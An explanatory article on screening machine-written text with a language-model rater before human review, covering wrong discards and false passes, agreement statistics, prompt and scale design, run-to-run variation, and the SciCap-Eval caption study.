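# Using a language model to screen generated text before human review: reliability and cost

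## What is screening with a language model, and how is its reliability measured?

Screening with a language model reduces the number of machine-written texts that people have to read. A language model is a program that writes text in response to instructions. Researchers who need captions, summaries or exam questions in bulk can have a model write far more than they will use, have a model score each one, discard the low scorers and pay people to judge only the rest. The scoring model is the *rater*, and the discarding step is the *pre-filter*. The idea spread after 2023, when Hsu, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 score chart captions and suggested using the scores to remove poor samples from training data (*GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions*, 2023).

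### The procedure

Suppose a model has written 1,000 captions for charts in scientific papers. Researchers show each caption to a language model acting as the rater, together with the paragraphs of the paper that mention the chart, and ask for a score from 1 (no help to a reader) to 6 (very helpful). A scale with so few levels is called a *coarse scale*. The rater is working *zero-shot* if its prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples and it has had no extra training for the task. The researchers then set a *cut-off*, the lowest score at which a caption is kept. If the cut-off is 4 and 520 captions reach it, those 520 go to human reviewers, who accept or reject each one, and the other 480 are discarded unread.

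People screen text with a language model because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. Only someone who can follow a paper can judge its captions, and Hsu and colleagues spent a few months and over $3,300 on human judgements of 3,600 captions. Model labels cost much less. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) used GPT-4 to label just over 75,000 texts for under $500, at about an hour per thousand.

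Even at those prices, Pangakis and Wolken's results are a good reason to keep human reviewers. They repeated 27 labelling tasks from published social science and compared GPT-4's labels with the original human labels. On nine of the tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the texts it should have flagged, was wrong about more than half of those it did flag, or both. On 20 of the 27, it was better at catching the texts it should flag than at avoiding wrong flags, so they proposed using the model as a first stage, with people checking everything it flags.

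If a model replaces the reviewers, its scores become the labels and all its mistakes go into the data. With screening, people still label every text that ends up in the data, so they will catch a bad caption that the model passes, but not a good one that it discards. The model has replaced the reviewers for the 480 discarded captions, and its mistakes there stay hidden unless someone reads a random sample of them (an *audit of discards*).

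### The two errors

Call a text a *good output* if the human reviewers would accept it and a *bad output* if they would reject it. A filter can then go wrong in two ways. A *wrong discard* is a good output that the filter throws away, and a *false pass* is a bad output that it keeps. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 captions are good:

| | Good output | Bad output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (score 4 to 6) | 340 | 180 (false passes) | 520 |
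| Discarded (score 1 to 3) | 60 (wrong discards) | 420 | 480 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Four numbers describe this table:

- The *base rate* p is the share of good outputs among all texts: 400/1,000 = 0.40.
- The *retention of good outputs* s is the share of good outputs that the filter keeps: 340/400 = 0.85. The wrong-discard rate is 1 − s, or 0.15.
- The *false-pass rate* f is the share of bad outputs that the filter keeps: 180/600 = 0.30.
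- The *keep rate* q is the share of all texts that the filter keeps. It equals ps + (1 − p)f, here 0.34 + 0.18 = 0.52.

Screening has raised the share of good captions from 40% in the original pile to 65% in the pile that people read (340 of 520). That gain depends heavily on the base rate. If only 100 of the 1,000 captions had been good, a filter with the same s and f would have kept 85 good captions and 270 bad ones, and the reviewers would have accepted just 24% of what they read. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for judging pass/fail raters by s and f. Accuracy and precision (the share of kept texts that are good) shift with the mix of texts in the test set, even when s and f stay the same. They recommend s − f, a statistic known as Youden's J, as the single summary. It is 0.55 in the example, and would be 0 for a filter that picked at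 random. J gives the two error rates equal weight, which a pre-filter's owner may not want, because a false pass adds one human review while a wrong discard permanently loses a good text.

The meanings of "precision" and "recall" depend on which class a study treats as "positive". Here the positive class is always the good output, but Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, made the opposite choice. They had a small model, GPT-5 Nano, filter machine-written questions for a search benchmark, then had researchers check 120 questions that the filter had discarded and 120 that it had kept. With "fail" as the positive class, they report a recall of 83.6% and a precision of 50.8%. Of the 120 kept questions, 12 were bad, and of the 120 discarded ones, 59 were good. Cho and Lee accept losing good questions because a flawed question does more damage to a benchmark than a missing one. We also can't calculate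 s and f directly from their counts, because they sampled equally from the two piles and the counts would first need weighting by the real size of each pile.

Some pipelines report only one of the two error rates. *DKL*, a 2026 paper on teaching models the content of books, had Llama 3.1 70B rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and dropped everything below a 10. *DKL* reports that this removed about 71% of the ill-formed pairs, so f was roughly 0.29. The filter shrank one book's set from 425 pairs to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554, but the 71% figure doesn't show how many of the dropped pairs were fine.

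### Measures of agreement

Most studies of raters report how closely the rater's scores match human scores, rather than s and f. They use one of several statistics, some of which compare the order of the scores while others compare the labels themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, advises interpreting the two kinds separately. It found 13 studies that reported a correlation with experts, with values from 0.40 to 0.94.

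Suppose reviewers score four captions 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the rater scores them 6, 3, 5 and 2.

*Kendall's tau* counts the pairs of texts that both sides put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The four captions make six pairs, and the two sides disagree only about the order of the middle two captions, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means that both sides put 70% of pairs in the same order.

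Coarse scales produce many ties, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for them. A rater that gave the captions 5, 5, 3 and 3 would put no pair in the wrong order, but its tau-b would be 0.82 because it ties two of the pairs. Finer scales can also produce ties. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and about two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

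*Spearman correlation* replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks match. For the four captions, it is 0.80. *Pearson correlation* uses the raw scores and measures how close they lie to a straight line. For the same captions, it is 0.60. All three statistics run from −1 to 1 but can give different values for the same data, as they do for the eight scores here, so it is a mistake to compare a tau from one paper with a Pearson from another. For one set of GPT-4 scores, Hsu and colleagues got a tau of 0.40, a Spearman of 0.49 and a Pearson of 0.50.

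*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the rater and a reviewer each accept 50 of 100 captions and give the same verdict on 80. Two people tossing coins would match on about 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The correction matters most when nearly all texts fall in one class. In one check in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a language model matched the human labels on 102 of 105 responses by calling every response faithful, including the three that people had marked inaccurate. Raw agreement is 97%, but kappa works out to zero. Used as a filter, this judge would pass every text (s = 1 and f = 1).

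Plain kappa treats scores of 5 and 6 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 6. *Weighted kappa* penalizes disagreements according to the distance between the two scores, usually squared. If the rater gives 5, 4, 2 and 1 where the reviewers give 6, 5, 3 and 2, plain kappa is −0.14, because no score matches, while squared-weight kappa is 0.83 and Pearson correlation is 1. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) use this kind of case in *Judge's Verdict* to argue that correlation isn't enough, because a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low could reach a correlation of 0.95 with a kappa of only 0.45. They want to know whether a model can replace a human annotator, and their objection is right for that purpose. A constant offset is acceptable in a pre-filter, because its owner can lower the cut-off by the same amount.

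*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for any number of reviewers, even if some reviewers skipped some texts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the squared difference between two reviewers' scores for the same caption averages 1, and the squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the full set averages 4, alpha is 0.75. Alpha also depends on the conditions under which the reviewers work. For SummEval, a widely used set of 1,600 rated news summaries, the experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, after they had seen one another's scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) cites both figures.

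The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from differences between reviewers or from noise. If half of the variation comes from the texts, the ICC of a single reviewer is 0.5. Averaging reduces noise, so the ICC of a five-person average would be 0.83. It therefore matters whether a paper reports the ICC of a single reviewer or of an average. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of its nine annotators, and an ICC of 0.996 for the average of their scores.

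These numbers mean little without a *human ceiling*, the agreement that qualified people reach with each other on the same task. Two PhD students who ranked the same batch of captions for Hsu and colleagues reached a tau of 0.427, so 0.9 is not a realistic target for a rater on that task. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) describes two ways to compute a ceiling with a larger panel. One correlates each reviewer with the average of the others, which shows how well a typical person does. The other, which is stricter, estimates how well a perfect predictor would do against the panel's average, given the noise in that average. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows that the square of this stricter ceiling approximates the correlation between two separate, similar panels. If two such panels would correlate at 0.49, even a perfect predictor would reach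 only about 0.70.

How good a rater looks depends on the ceiling it is compared with. On the coherence of SummEval summaries, Narayanan found that an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated with the expert average at 0.57. A single expert correlated with the other two at 0.72, and the stricter ceiling, set by a perfect predictor, was 0.89. The model's correlation was therefore 79% of a typical expert's and 64% of a perfect predictor's.

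### Single texts and system averages

Much of the published agreement between raters and reviewers compares average scores for systems, meaning the programs that wrote the texts. These averages can match even when the scores for individual texts are uncorrelated. For example, suppose two captioning systems each write two captions. Reviewers give the first system's captions 5 and 3, and the rater gives them 3 and 5. Reviewers give the second system's captions 3 and 1, and the rater gives them 1 and 3. Both sets of scores average 4 for the first system and 2 for the second, but the correlation across the four captions is zero. With a cut-off of 4, the filter would keep a caption that the reviewers scored 3 and throw out the one they scored 5.

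Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) define the two levels formally in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all documents, then correlates the averages. A summary-level correlation correlates the scores of the systems' summaries of each document, then averages those correlations over documents. ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts words shared with a human-written summary, correlated with the same human ratings of news summaries at about 0.6 at the system level and about 0.3 at the summary level.

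System-level figures are suited to deciding which of two systems is better, and *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses them for that purpose. A pre-filter judges one text at a time, so only text-level agreement is relevant to it. Human ratings show the same gap between levels. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated model responses and agreed only modestly on single responses, with ICCs between 0.18 and 0.43. Their average ratings per model were still steady enough to correlate at 0.51 with the averages from a panel of language models.

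A text-level correlation can also overstate how well a rater judges quality. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the higher correlation came from telling prompts apart. Picking the highest-scored of four answers captured only 21% of the gain that perfect picking would have brought. This is less of a problem for a filter that applies one cut-off to all the captions, because it compares captions for different charts. But if the rater's scores mostly reflect which charts are easy to caption, the filter will tend to throw out the captions for hard charts together, including good ones.

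### Correlation and the cut-off

Even a good text-level correlation leaves open how a filter will behave, because it counts errors everywhere on the scale and a filter is affected only by errors that carry a text across the cut-off. In this invented case reviewers and two raters have scored ten captions, and a caption is good if the reviewers gave it 4 or more:

| Caption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
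|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Both raters have a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the reviewers, and each is off by one point on four captions. With a cut-off of 4, rater A keeps all five good captions and no bad ones (s = 1, f = 0). Rater B rejects two of the five good captions and keeps two of the five bad ones (s = 0.6, f = 0.4). Rater A's mistakes don't change any decisions because they are at the ends of the scale, while rater B's are all at the border between good and bad. With a cut-off of 3, rater B would keep all five good captions but still keep the two bad ones, and no cut-off separates the good captions from the bad ones using rater B's scores.

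A real rater also shows how a high correlation can hide errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Its totals correlated with the true totals at 0.921, but it marked 10.4% of the missing items as present and 0.1% of the present items as missing. With a pass mark anywhere from four to seven items, between 4% and 10% of its pass/fail decisions were wrong. Zhu recommends reporting the two error rates separately. The distinction matters a great deal for a pre-filter, because this judge's mistakes are nearly all lenient and would reach human reviewers, while a judge with the same correlation and the opposite bias would discard good answers before review.

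## How is the rater prompted, and does the rating scale matter?

The wording of the prompt and the rating scale both affect which texts a rater keeps. They can make the same model score more harshly or more leniently, or bunch its scores around a single value.

### The parts of a rating prompt

A zero-shot rating prompt usually has five parts: a role, the source material, a criterion, a scale with labelled points and an output format. In this example, the model rates a chart caption from 1 to 5. A program fills in the slots in braces.

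```
You review captions for charts in scientific papers.

Paragraphs that mention the chart:
{paragraphs}

Caption:
{caption}

How well does the caption help a reader understand the chart?
1 = wrong, or describes a different chart
2 = names the topic but not what the chart plots
3 = explains what the chart plots but not what it shows
4 = explains what the chart plots and gives the main finding
5 = as 4, and also explains all symbols and abbreviations

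Reply only with a JSON object: {"score": <whole number, 1 to 5>}
```

The first line sets the rater's role. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tells each model that it is an expert in the task, such as evaluating summaries. The paragraphs let the rater check the caption against the paper. Without them, it could judge little more than whether the caption reads well.

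The criterion should match the decision that the reviewers will make. Researchers who want several scores can ask for them separately or together. In *G-EVAL*, an early study of GPT-4 as a rater, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used a separate prompt for each of four qualities of a news summary. Li and colleagues asked for scores on the same four qualities, plus an overall score, in one reply. A single reply is cheaper, but the model may anchor its later scores on the earlier ones. A filter used for a single accept-or-reject decision needs only one score.

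The prompt's author can use the labels on the scale to define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable text. In the example, if the reviewers will accept any caption that gives the main finding, their boundary lies between 3 and 4, and the labels for those points describe the difference. If only the two ends of the scale had labels, the model would have to guess where the boundary was.

The parts of the prompt are also worth checking for contradictions. Liu and colleagues had the model write its own evaluation steps from the criterion, and one of the published steps asks for a score from 1 to 10 but then gives 5 as the highest score.

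A program then has to extract the score from the reply, a step called *parsing*. JSON, a simple data format, makes this easier because the program can look up the value stored under "score". Searching free text for the first number is riskier because in "On a scale of 1 to 5, I give this a 4", the first number is 1. The program should also check that the score is a whole number within the range. It can accept harmless variations, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) do in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by allowing "true" and "false" in any mix of upper and lower case.

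If the program can't parse a reply, it can query the model again. After two or three failures, the caption should go to the human reviewers without a score. The program should not record a failed reply as 0, because the filter would then throw out a caption over a formatting problem. Failures may also cluster in certain kinds of text, such as captions full of formulas, so a pipeline should log how many there are and where they occur.

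### Bunched scores and ties

Liu and colleagues found that one score often dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that the models usually replied in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both produce ties, which a filter can't separate. If 500 of 1,000 captions score 3, the cut-off must keep or reject all 500 and can't pick out the best 200.

Their remedy uses the model's own uncertainty. A language model writes one *token* at a time (a word, part of a word or a digit), and before each token it computes a probability for every possible choice. Liu and colleagues multiplied each score by its probability and added up the results:

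score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

Suppose a rater gives these probabilities to two captions:

| | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.20 |
| Caption B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.80 |

Both captions would most likely get a 3, but the weighted scores are 0.10 + 2.10 + 1.00 = 3.20 for A and 0.50 + 2.10 + 0.20 = 2.80 for B. With a cut-off of 3, the filter now keeps A and discards B.

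Not every model's provider reveals these probabilities. OpenAI didn't for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues sent each prompt 20 times and used the share of runs that gave each score. They set the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to 1. (At 0, the model always takes the most likely token.) Weighting scores by their share of the runs is the same as taking the average of the runs, so the second remedy is simply to run the rater several times and average. For the two captions above and a cut-off of 3, the chance of being kept depends on the number of runs:

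| Runs averaged | Chance of keeping A | Chance of keeping B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 20 | 98% | 6% |

With one run, the filter would usually keep both texts. With three runs, it would keep B about half the time, and with 20 runs it would separate the two almost every time, at 20 times the price. Averaging more runs helps only if the rater tends to score worse text lower. If the reviewers would prefer B, averaging makes the filter wrong more consistently.

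The gains from weighting were modest. On SummEval, the set of rated news summaries, it raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.502 to 0.514, and GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties. Their version of tau counts a tie neither for nor against the rater, so breaking ties creates new chances to be wrong. For a filter, the main benefit of weighting is that the cut-off can move in smaller steps.

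Token probabilities are less informative for the many current models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has often settled the score by the time the model writes the digit, so the probabilities reflect little of the initial uncertainty. Repeated runs, each with new reasoning, show more of this uncertainty.

### Differences between identical runs

A model can rate the same text differently when given the same prompt again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) sent identical prompts to three open models three times each and measured how well each model agreed with itself, using Krippendorff's alpha. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict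 in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

When a model scores the same item more than once, most of the changes in score can be small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored 312 machine-made copies of tables three times each. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the copies. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 2.58 points, but the largest was 25. In a filter, the small changes affect the result only for texts near the cut-off.

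Averages over many texts hide these changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, had GPT-4o mini score 200 examples per task ten times. The average scores were steady enough to tell strong models from weak ones, with 95% confidence intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. A better check for a filter is to count the pass/fail decisions that change between runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, has GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times and measures how often all four runs agree, both on the exact ratings and on the pass/fail decisions.

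Setting the temperature to 0 is the cheapest way to get repeatable scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score student essays, found that between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation came from the temperature setting of 0.7. At 0, one model gave the same scores every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that a temperature of 0 makes a rater less accurate, but the evidence for this is thin. In their summary task, it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, about the same as or less than the normal variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Temperature 0 is therefore a reasonable default for a filter, while voting is slightly more accurate at three times the price.

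A model can rate consistently and still be wrong. In the essay audit, nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of at least 0.80 from a single run, but there was only one set of essays, out of four, where the best model came closer to the human scores than two trained human raters came to each other. Each model was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, and changing the temperature barely affected this bias. Moving the cut-off wouldn't fully correct the problem, because the models still fell short after the audit subtracted each one's average bias. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports a model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

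Switching models changes more decisions than rerunning the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single model's verdicts at temperature 1 were 86% consistent between runs, while different models agreed 76% of the time.

### Which scale agrees best with people?

Three studies have looked at the choice of scale, and at first sight they disagree.

Li and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students did the three scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart. The study then used an intraclass correlation (ICC) to compare the average human score for each item with the average model score:

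| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, but the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is small and the best scale varies by task. Each of the lower three rows is based on only 25 items. The human raters may also partly explain the weak result for 0–10, since the six men in the study agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898).

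In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, ten or more people rated each of about 500 sentences for sentiment, and 15 rated each of another 500 or so for toxicity, always from 1 to 7. Ten models then rated the same sentences on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) with three levels of prompt detail, for 120 combinations per task. The researchers converted every score to the 1–7 range and found that the models' scores differed from the human average by 0.44 points per sentence on the two finer scales and 0.55 on the two coarser ones. Some of the difference between the finer and coarser scales arises because the average of ten people's scores is often a fraction such as 4.6, which a rater limited to whole numbers can't match.

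Changing only the scale shifted a toxicity rater's average bias by as much as 0.93 points. This shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the models tended to overrate toxicity, probably because they interpreted 0 as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Among the other scales, the largest shift was 0.29. A caption filter should also avoid centred scales, since 0 could mean either a mediocre caption or no opinion.

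*ELITR-Bench* (Thonet et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to score answers to questions about meetings from 1 to 10. The scores formed only three groups that differed in human ratings (roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so the paper questioned the common use of 5-point and 10-point scales. Following this argument, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) used a scale of 0 to 2 to compare three question-answering systems. Even with this shorter scale, the model and the one human rater agreed on the best system but ordered the other two differently.

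Much of the disagreement comes from what each study means by a scale. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. Their result therefore concerns the range of numbers and doesn't show that five or six levels are enough. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 1–7 scale had only seven levels, and it did slightly worse than the finer scales. The tasks differ too. Toxicity and sentiment are fairly easy to judge from a single sentence, whereas judging the answers in *ELITR-Bench* involved long transcripts. The studies also use different measures. Average error falls when a rater can use fractions, while a count of distinguishable groups ignores any levels that carry no information. GPT-4 is also much older than the models in the other two studies.

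A filter needs only one reliable boundary. None of the three studies counted wrong discards and false passes at a cut-off, but based on Thonet and colleagues' groups, a cut-off of 6 on their scale would fall on a real boundary, while a cut-off of 8 would split answers that people rate about the same. A scale of 1 to 5 is enough if one of its steps matches the reviewers' decision and the rater can reliably tell the two sides apart. A finer scale helps if the rater uses the extra levels to separate texts near that step.

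Changing the rating scale also means choosing the cut-off again, because 3 out of 5 does not always correspond to 60 out of 100. Li and colleagues compared each model's scores for the same items on 0–5 and 0–100 scales. The average ICC was 0.94 for sentence similarity but 0.77 for news summaries, where Mistral 7B, the smallest model, reached only 0.54.

### Detailed prompts, examples and leniency

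Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared rating prompts with different amounts of detail. The shortest contained a sentence of instructions and the scale. The longest added a description of every scale point, scoring principles, steps to follow and many labelled examples, so it was no longer zero-shot. The added detail made almost no difference for sentiment. For toxicity, which people also found harder to agree on, alpha against the human ratings rose from 0.910 to 0.941. The long prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the study which of them helped.

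Other evidence for these additions is weak. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that neither labelled examples nor asking the model to reason step by step made their raters more consistent or accurate. Liu and colleagues added evaluation steps, which raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation from 0.500 to 0.514, with the largest gain for fluency (0.403 to 0.455).

Detail had a clearer effect on which errors a rater made. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten models decide whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were right, with the correct answer in the prompt. Accuracy was about the same for all three prompts, but the share of mistakes that were lenient (accepting a wrong answer) fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Their totals translate into these counts, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt:

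| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Medium | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Longest | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

If the rater were used as a filter, the last column would show the answers it wrongly discarded. The longest prompt tripled these, probably because each added rule gave the models another reason to reject an answer. For example, it told them to fail an answer with a critical error in its reasoning even if the final result looked plausible. If reviewers will read everything that passes anyway, strict rules like this belong in the reviewers' instructions rather than the rater's.

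The choice of model mattered even more. Lenient mistakes, in which the model accepted a wrong answer, made up 41.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes and 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini was the least accurate of the ten models, at 94.1%, but out of 3,600 verdicts it rejected only about 6 right answers, against about 93 for GPT-5.6 Terra. It also accepted about 208 wrong ones, against 65. Gemini would therefore have been the safer pre-filter for someone who needs to keep the good texts and can pay people to catch the bad ones. Part of its leniency may be specific to this test, because another Gemini model wrote the answers.

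These numbers come from an easier task than rating captions, since the models could compare each answer with the correct one. The labels also depend partly on the models' own verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed, and settled only the other 47 answers by hand.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at the default, and 66.9% of mistakes were lenient at low effort, compared with 69.2% at the default. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't vary effort in the sentiment and toxicity tasks, so it may matter more when there is no correct answer to compare against. Low effort is a sensible first choice for a caption filter because it is cheaper, as long as the filter's owner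 compares the two settings on a human-labelled sample.

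## How well do models' ratings of captions match human judgement?

On captions for scientific charts, GPT-4 agreed with PhD students about as well as two PhD students agreed with each other. This agreement was modest, and the 2023 test used captions much weaker than those models write now. Later studies of image captions found large differences between raters, and found that models agreed only weakly with people when all the captions were good.

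### The SciCap-Eval study

Hsu and colleagues built a test set called SciCap-Eval from 600 line charts in computer science papers, 200 each from computer vision, language processing and human-computer interaction. Each chart had six captions. The paper's authors wrote one, and three came from versions of Pegasus, a summarising model. The first version received the paragraphs that mention the chart, the second received those paragraphs plus the text inside the image (axis titles, legend), and the third received only that text. TrOCR, a model that works from the image itself, generated the fifth caption, and a program made the sixth by putting the axis names into a template.

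Fifteen PhD students each took 40 charts from their own field and ranked the six captions for each chart by how much they helped a reader understand it. Twenty undergraduates, mostly in computer science and information science, had a simpler task because ranking six captions took them too long. They labelled each caption as helpful, unhelpful or unsure. They also flagged faulty items, such as damaged images, and removing these reduced the set from 3,600 captions to 3,159.

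The models scored one caption at a time. The zero-shot prompt contained the caption and the paragraphs that mention the chart, but not the chart itself, and asked for a rating from 1 to 6 and an explanation. If a model gave no usable score, the study recorded a 1.

Kendall's tau with the PhD students' rankings came out as follows:

| Rater | Tau |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with example captions in the prompt | 0.429 |
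| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.401 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.370 |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 0.342 |
| GPT-4, using yes/no questions | 0.334 |
| Undergraduates | 0.195 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot, without the paragraphs | 0.125 |
| Falcon 7B, zero-shot | 0.048 |

For the first row, the researchers added three of the captions that PhD students had ranked highest and three that they had ranked lowest. For the question method, GPT-4 first wrote at most five questions that a good caption should answer, then scored the caption by the share of them it judged answered. This did worse than asking GPT-4 for a rating, perhaps because a caption can be helpful in ways that the questions miss.

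The paragraphs that mention the chart made the largest difference, but GPT-4 did almost as well with only the first of them. Tau was 0.392 with that paragraph and 0.399 with all of them in the same comparison. A filter's owner could therefore send one paragraph per caption and pay for less input. But the software that looks for these paragraphs found none for 18.81% of the figures in the original SciCap collection, from which the charts came. A rater would be close to guessing on such captions, so they should go straight to the human reviewers.

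GPT-4 appears to agree with PhD students about as well as they agree with each other, but the human figure is uncertain. It is a tau of 0.427 between two students who ranked the same batch of only ten charts. Random rankings of six items give tau values with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so an average over ten charts has a standard error of roughly 0.11. The true agreement between PhD students could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.65. The reference rankings are also noisy because 15 students ranked 40 charts each, with only one person per chart. In a survey afterwards, most of the students said they prioritised accuracy, while others cared more about how well the caption summarised the chart or how much information it contained.

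GPT-4's lead over the undergraduates is harder to interpret. The undergraduates had three labels for six captions, which produces many ties, while GPT-4 could use six levels. Their rating screen also asked them to read the caption and the chart but didn't mention the paragraphs, and GPT-4 did worse than the undergraduates when it wasn't given the paragraphs. The two groups of human raters also valued different qualities. The undergraduates' labels correlated most with whether a caption stated the chart's main message (0.479). The PhD students' rankings correlated most with whether it used words that appear in the chart (0.299), followed by whether it stated the main message (0.195). In *Five Years of SciCap*, a retrospective by the team behind the dataset, Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) sum up the study as showing that language models judge captions like PhD students and unlike undergraduates.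 The similarity to PhD students is roughly right, but the difference from undergraduates may be due as much to the different tasks as to the different people.

### Spotting poor captions and picking good ones

A filter mainly has to recognise bad captions, and SciCap-Eval found that GPT-4 was better at this than at recognising the best ones.

The evidence comes from two ways of turning a ranking into numbers. The first way gives the top caption 1, the next 1/2, and so on down to 1/6 for the sixth. The gap between first and second place is 0.5, but between fifth and sixth it is only 0.03, so a rater's correlation with these numbers depends mostly on whether it gives the top caption a high score. The second way reverses the order, with 1 for the worst caption and 1/6 for the best, so the correlation depends mostly on whether the worst caption gets a low score. A good rater's correlation is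 negative in this case, and only its size matters.

Two invented raters show how the measures separate the skills. One recognises only the worst caption and the other only the best:

| | Scores for captions ranked 1st to 6th | Picking good | Spotting poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the worst | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 0.38 | −0.92 |
| Recognises only the best | 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.92 | −0.38 |

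A rater that reproduced the full ranking with scores from 6 down to 1 would reach 0.88 in size on both measures, so the two are comparable. These are the results from Hsu and colleagues, without the minus signs:

| Rater | Picking good | Spotting poor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.391 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4 with example captions | 0.425 | 0.513 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.383 | 0.433 |
| GPT-3.5 with example captions | 0.403 | 0.402 |
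| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 0.326 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4, using open questions | 0.277 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot, without the paragraphs | 0.193 | 0.078 |
| Undergraduates | 0.206 | 0.196 |

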